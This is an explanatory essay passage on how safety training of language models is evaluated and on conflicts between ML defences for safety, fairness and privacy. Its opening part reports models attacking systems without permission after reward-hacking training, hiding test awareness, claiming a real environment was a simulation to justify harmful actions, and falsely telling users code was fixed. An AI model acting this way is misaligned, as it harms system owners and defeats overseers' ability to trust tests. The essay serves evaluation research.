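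Ordinary tests can miss the effect even when it is severe. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable. The model seemed aligned in tests without an obvious grader. But in simulated cybersecurity tasks with a score to win, it attacked systems it had no permission to touch, which it never did before this training.

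### Whether the benefit is overstated or partly hidden

If anti-scheming training had no real benefit, the trained models must have recognised almost every test as a test. By the formula above, if o3 misbehaved as often as before in the tests it didn't recognise, it must have recognised at least 97% of all tests to bring covert actions down from 13% to 0.4%. The figure for o4-mini is about the same. But both models said they were being tested in only about 5% of samples, and Apollo Research found that models often guessed wrongly what a test was for. The models could have recognised that many tests without saying so, but this seems unlikely, so most of the reduction in these tests is probably real.

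Users would probably see a smaller improvement. OpenAI also tested the training on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of about 55%. Covert actions fell by 97%, but OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods and can't be compared directly. The 55% reduction is still a more realistic guide to what to expect in everyday use.

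Tests can also hide a benefit by making a model look worse than it is. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

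Anthropic then recreated the situation in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. If those statements were sincere and the models would not act harmfully on real systems, the test understates their improvement.

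The original incident gives a reason to doubt this. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the environment look more real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its talk of a simulation may have been partly an excuse to continue.

Anthropic found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced such biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. But its audits before release had not revealed any signs of misbehaviour this serious, and they had never included a cybersecurity exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation and others suggested reality. Anthropic says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

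A better experiment would give the same tests to a model with and without safety training, and edit the reasoning of both versions to add or remove statements that they are being tested. With those statements removed, the difference between the two versions would better estimate how much safety training helps in real use, though the models could still be aware of the test without writing it down.

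Developers can also build tests from real requests, which give a model little reason to suspect a test. Anthropic reran 9,000 past requests from its own staff's use of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. But that result is still compatible with a true sabotage rate of about 1 in 3,000, and few ordinary coding requests give a model much reason to sabotage anything.

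## Combining defences for safety, fairness and privacy

Developers also defend models against unfairness and privacy leaks. For example, a model that screens loan applications may treat women worse than men, and a model trained on medical records may reveal whose records it learned from. Researchers usually develop these defences separately, but a product may need several at once, and a defence against one problem can make another worse.

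### Memorisation as a common cause

In *SoK*, their survey of defences in machine learning, Duddu and colleagues looked for a common cause of these effects. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation underlie many of the unintended interactions. A model overfits if it does well on its training data but worse on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record i:

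mem(i) = P(correct on i, with i in the training data) − P(correct on i, with i left out).

Suppose researchers train many copies of a model on data that includes a blurry photo of a cat, and 95% of the copies label the photo correctly. Only 30% of copies trained without the photo do. Its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so the model gets it right mostly because it trained on that photo. An ordinary cat photo would score close to 0, because the model can learn to label it from other cat photos. Models therefore tend to memorise unusual records, including many from small groups.

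A defence that changes how much a model memorises can affect any risk that depends on memorisation. The survey lists factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as training set size, and describes how each defence and risk relates to them. Duddu and colleagues used this framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

### Differential privacy and small groups

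Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. If two training sets differ by one record, the probability of any particular result can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method changes each step of training:

1. Calculate the gradient for each record separately.
2. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which is called clipping.
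3. Add up the gradients and add random noise to the total.
4. Update the weights with the noisy total.

Clipping affects small groups more. Suppose a training step uses 990 records from a large group and 10 from a small one. The model already handles the large group well, so that group's gradients each have length 0.5, while the small group's each have length 8. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the large group contributes 495 to the update and the small group 80. With a clipping limit of 1, the large group still contributes 495 but the small group only 10, so the small group's share falls from about 14% to 2%. The noise added for privacy can also obscure a contribution of 10 much more easily than one of 495.

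Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, measured the overall loss of accuracy on two sets of images. For pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 86.8% with ε at 1.36. For photos of faces, which the model sorted by age, it fell from 80.3% to 74.1% with ε at 2.89.

An average like this can hide a much larger loss for some types of picture. In a hypothetical case where common types made up 95% of the clothing pictures and accuracy on them fell by 3 points, accuracy on the other 5% would have to fall by 26 points to produce the overall drop of 4.15. The paper cites a 2019 study in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy does affect demographic groups unequally. Other researchers have reduced the disparity by varying the clipping. The paper also cites theoretical results that no classifier with two categories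 can be private, fair and highly accurate at once.

### Adversarial training and leaks about the training data

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels very slightly. Adversarial training defends against this by looking for the small change δ that most increases the loss on each training image x, then training the model on the altered image x + δ. In the clothing experiment, it raised accuracy on attacked images from 8.0% to 76.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 91.0% to 86.9%.

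Adversarial training also makes membership inference easier. In this attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that a person attended a certain clinic. The simplest version guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. Let a be the model's accuracy on its training data and b its accuracy on new data. If half of the records come from each source, the guess is right with probability

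(a + 1 − b)/2.

If both clothing models got 99% of their training images right, then given their measured accuracies on new images, the guess would be right 54% of the time for the ordinary model and 56% for the adversarially trained one. An attacker could do better against the adversarially trained model by showing it altered images, because it was trained to resist alterations specifically of its training images. If it got 95% of altered training images right and 76.6% of altered new ones, the guess would be right about 59% of the time.

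The accuracies on training images are invented, but *SoK* cites two studies that found greater leakage after adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a model's behaviour on training data easier to distinguish from its behaviour on new data, which increases leakage. But it also moves the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, further from most training records, and the survey associates greater distance with less leakage. The survey's framework explains the result better than it would have predicted it, because these two relationships alone don't show which effect is larger.

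Both mechanisms come mainly from earlier work on classifiers trained on the same data many times. Language models generally overfit less, but they can still memorise passages word for word, especially those repeated in the training data. The conjecture may therefore partly apply to language models too.

### Defences at different stages can still conflict

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, while differential privacy brings it closer. A developer who wants both may have to redesign the training method, which takes expertise. Knowing in advance which existing defences work together without modification would make this much easier.

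Two defences that act at the same stage (before, during or after training) may not interfere with each other at all, and a defence applied at a later stage can undo an earlier one. The simple rule that two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages therefore fails in both directions.

To be able to prove later that someone has copied a model, its owner can watermark it by adding a small white square to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. The model learns to give that label to any image containing the square, and a copy of the model will do the same. Attackers use the same technique, called a backdoor, to make models misbehave. A defence that removes backdoors doesn't distinguish the owner's from an attacker's, so it also removes the watermark.

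Duddu, Zhang and Asokan replace the simple rule with a procedure called Def\Con, which asks two or three of these questions about any pair of defences:

1. Do both act at the same stage? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Does the one applied later change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, it will override the earlier one, and they conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a known risk, such as a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
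4. Does the later defence reduce that risk, even unintentionally? If so, they conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.

One example is a backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training. The watermark is added to the data before training, so the two defences act at different stages and the procedure moves to the third question. The answer is yes, because the watermark uses a backdoor. The answer to the fourth question is also yes, because adversarial training targets altered images but also weakens backdoors. The procedure therefore predicts a conflict, which earlier experiments had found, while the simple rule would have predicted that the two defences were compatible.

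Fine-tuning a model to remove backdoors can completely erase its watermark. In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained on clothing pictures responded to its watermark 99.9% of the time before fine-tuning on clean images and 10.2% of the time afterwards, about the rate expected by chance with ten types of clothing.

### How well the procedure predicts conflicts

Def\Con correctly predicted the outcomes of 7 of 8 combinations from earlier research, while the simple rule got 4 right. Def\Con's one mistake was to predict that differential privacy would destroy a watermark in the training data. The watermark in the earlier experiment was subtle enough to survive, so the details of a defence can matter as much as its type.

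The researchers then tested 30 new pairs of defences on the clothing and face images, training each model five times. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence worked worse than it did alone on at least one dataset. Def\Con was right about 27 pairs. According to the paper's text, the simple rule was right about 18, but the paper's breakdown of the results adds up to only 16.

These totals make the task look harder than it was, because calling all 30 pairs compatible would have been right for 22 of them. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. Def\Con identified all 22 compatible pairs and 5 of the 8 conflicts, so its balanced accuracy was (100% + 62.5%)/2, or about 81%. The simple rule scored 36%, below the 50% from calling every pair compatible. Adjusting the settings of one pair later removed its conflict, which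 raised Def\Con's score to 86%.

All five conflicts that the procedure detected involved a backdoor watermark followed by a defence that removes backdoors. The researchers did not test the prediction that a later defence overrides an earlier one at the same stage. It applied to ten pairs of defences that both act during training, which they left for future work because combining them would require non-standard methods.

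One of the procedure's mistakes is to pass the combination of adversarial training followed by pruning, which deletes weights to remove backdoors. It passes at question 3 because adversarial training doesn't use a known risk. But pruning lowered accuracy on attacked clothing images from 76.6% to 46.0%, and on attacked faces from 37.4% to zero. The researchers suspect that some of the same weights store both the backdoor and the resistance to attacks. If so, pruning overrides the earlier defence, and the procedure misses this because it checks for overriding only when both defences act at the same stage.

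The questions also cover only the harm that a later defence does to an earlier one. An earlier defence can also make a later one less effective. For example, models trained only on clean text were harder to steer away from toxic language than models whose training data included some 4chan posts. However, the procedure would correctly allow data filtering followed by circuit breaking, which together resisted a wider range of attacks than either defence alone.

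Def\Con is a sensible first check because it takes almost no computation. Ten defences form only 45 pairs, far fewer than the total number of possible combinations. However, checking pairs can miss an interaction that appears only when three defences are present. The researchers tried a few sets of three, which mostly worked, but too few to show how often the pairwise answers fail. Their definition of a conflict also leaves out general accuracy, so two defences can count as compatible even if the model becomes less useful.

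### Side effects in fourteen language models

In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for similar effects in language models. Their framework, CrossRiskEval, tests whether a defence against one risk changes other risks. They downloaded 14 models that already had defences applied by other people, along with the original versions. The models cover 12 defence methods, including preference tuning against toxic language, unlearning, weight edits that reduce gender stereotypes, and differential privacy.

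The safety tests covered compliance with harmful requests, over-refusal and toxic language. The fairness tests covered whether a model agreed with stereotypes, whether it recognised them, and how it answered biased questions. The privacy tests included two on how a model handles private information and one on whether it would reveal email addresses from a public archive of messages from Enron, a bankrupt energy company.

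For each test, they calculated the relative change,

|score before − score after| / score before,

and used a t-test, a standard check for whether a difference could be due to chance. The table counts their results by whether the risk significantly rose, significantly fell or did neither.

| Target of the defence | Risk tested | Worse | Better | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Privacy | 10 | 3 | 2 |
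| Safety | Fairness | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | Safety | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The fairness defences had the most consistent effects. All four models did worse on every privacy test, complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. The safety defences had mixed effects. Beaver-7B, for instance, became much less willing to answer direct questions about private matters, and its risk on that test fell by 83%, but it leaked 3% more email addresses. Meng and colleagues call this masking, because a developer who asked only direct questions would see the improvement and miss the increase in leaks.

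The sizes of these changes are hard to interpret, partly because the tables give only relative changes. A Mistral model leaked 71.43% more email addresses after preference tuning against gender bias, which could mean a rise from 7 addresses to 12 or from 700 to 1,200. Four of the changes are exactly 100.0% and none is larger, which suggests that a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, fell to zero, not that the risk doubled. A model can score zero on a multiple-choice test by declining to choose or by answering in an unexpected format, and neither would mean it had become more biased.

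The t-tests may also overstate the significance of the results. Meng and colleagues collected five answers to each question, but for multiple-choice tests they used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If the t-tests compared those five runs, almost any difference would look significant, however few questions it came from. Even a 0.84% change in agreement with stereotypes was significant in these t-tests.

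Most of the comparisons also do not control for the effects of extra training. The model with differential privacy is an exception, because the researchers compared it with a model fine-tuned without the defence on the same documents for the same number of passes. Its risk rose by 45% for harmful requests and by 40% for biased questions. This is probably the study's best evidence that a defence itself caused a side effect, although it comes from a single pair of models.

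All 14 models are public, have 7 or 13 billion parameters, and are built on systems such as Llama 2 and early versions of Mistral. They are small and old by the standards of 2026, and most had a single defence added after their main training. A developer that trains for safety, fairness and privacy together might avoid many of these losses or run into others.

### Privacy defences and bias

In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues concluded that privacy defences often make bias worse. In the revised version, they conclude that these defences have negligible side effects on fairness or even improve it. The revision added experiments on two smaller models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. From these experiments, they report that fairness defences damage privacy but privacy defences do little harm to fairness. One fairness defence raised Gemma's risk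 on a privacy test by 98%.

The results for the original five privacy defences, which didn't change between versions, don't support the current, revised conclusion well. Eight of those 15 results show more bias and only two show less. A rise in the score for recognising stereotypes counts as an increased risk in the table but as an improvement in part of the text. If it counts as an improvement, seven results are worse and three are better, which is still closer to the first version's conclusion.

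The new experiments may well show little harm, but they cover only two privacy defences on two very small models. The effect probably depends on the defence. Gradient ascent, a form of unlearning that trains a model to do worse on selected text, hardly changed agreement with stereotypes, while training a model to answer "I don't know" raised it by 14%. Four of the five original methods removed news articles to protect copyright, so their results are weak evidence about defences for personal data.

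### Neurons that affect more than one risk

Meng and colleagues propose that some of these side effects occur because several risks share the same neurons, which are small units inside the network. To find the neurons behind a risk, they took 100 prompts with risky answers. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the risky answer. The total is the neuron's score, which is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

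Researchers selected roughly the top 0.1% of neurons by importance to each risk, then looked for ones with opposite effects on two risks. In one Mistral model, about 458 neurons mattered for fairness. Of these, 26 had opposite effects on fairness and privacy, and 19 on fairness and safety. If a defence turns down a neuron that promotes biased answers but suppresses answers that reveal private information, the model becomes less biased but leaks more private information.

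The overlap is much larger than chance would produce. The model has about 458,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 458 would share less than one on average. But some neurons may matter for most answers. Repeating the analysis with a harmless subject, such as cooking, would show whether the overlap is specific to these risks.

The researchers also checked whether the activations of these neurons had shifted in the direction expected from the test results. For safety defences, the activations had shifted that way in four of the five models, for both fairness and privacy. Random guesses about the direction would be right for at least four of five models about 19% of the time, so one such result is weak evidence, though most of the other defences showed the same agreement.

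By definition, the shared neurons push two risks in opposite directions, so they can explain a trade-off between those risks but not why a defence makes both worse. To test properly whether these neurons cause the side effect, a developer could apply the same defence to two copies of the model, once normally and once with the shared neurons' weights frozen. If they do, the side effect should be smaller in the second copy. Meng and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy but haven't tried it.

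Their study leaves out separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs because these don't change the model itself. Filters can still pick up side effects from the models that supply their training data. In August 2026, researchers reported that guard models, a kind of safety classifier, can mistake the wording of a refusal for a sign of harmlessness if their training data came from refusal-trained models.
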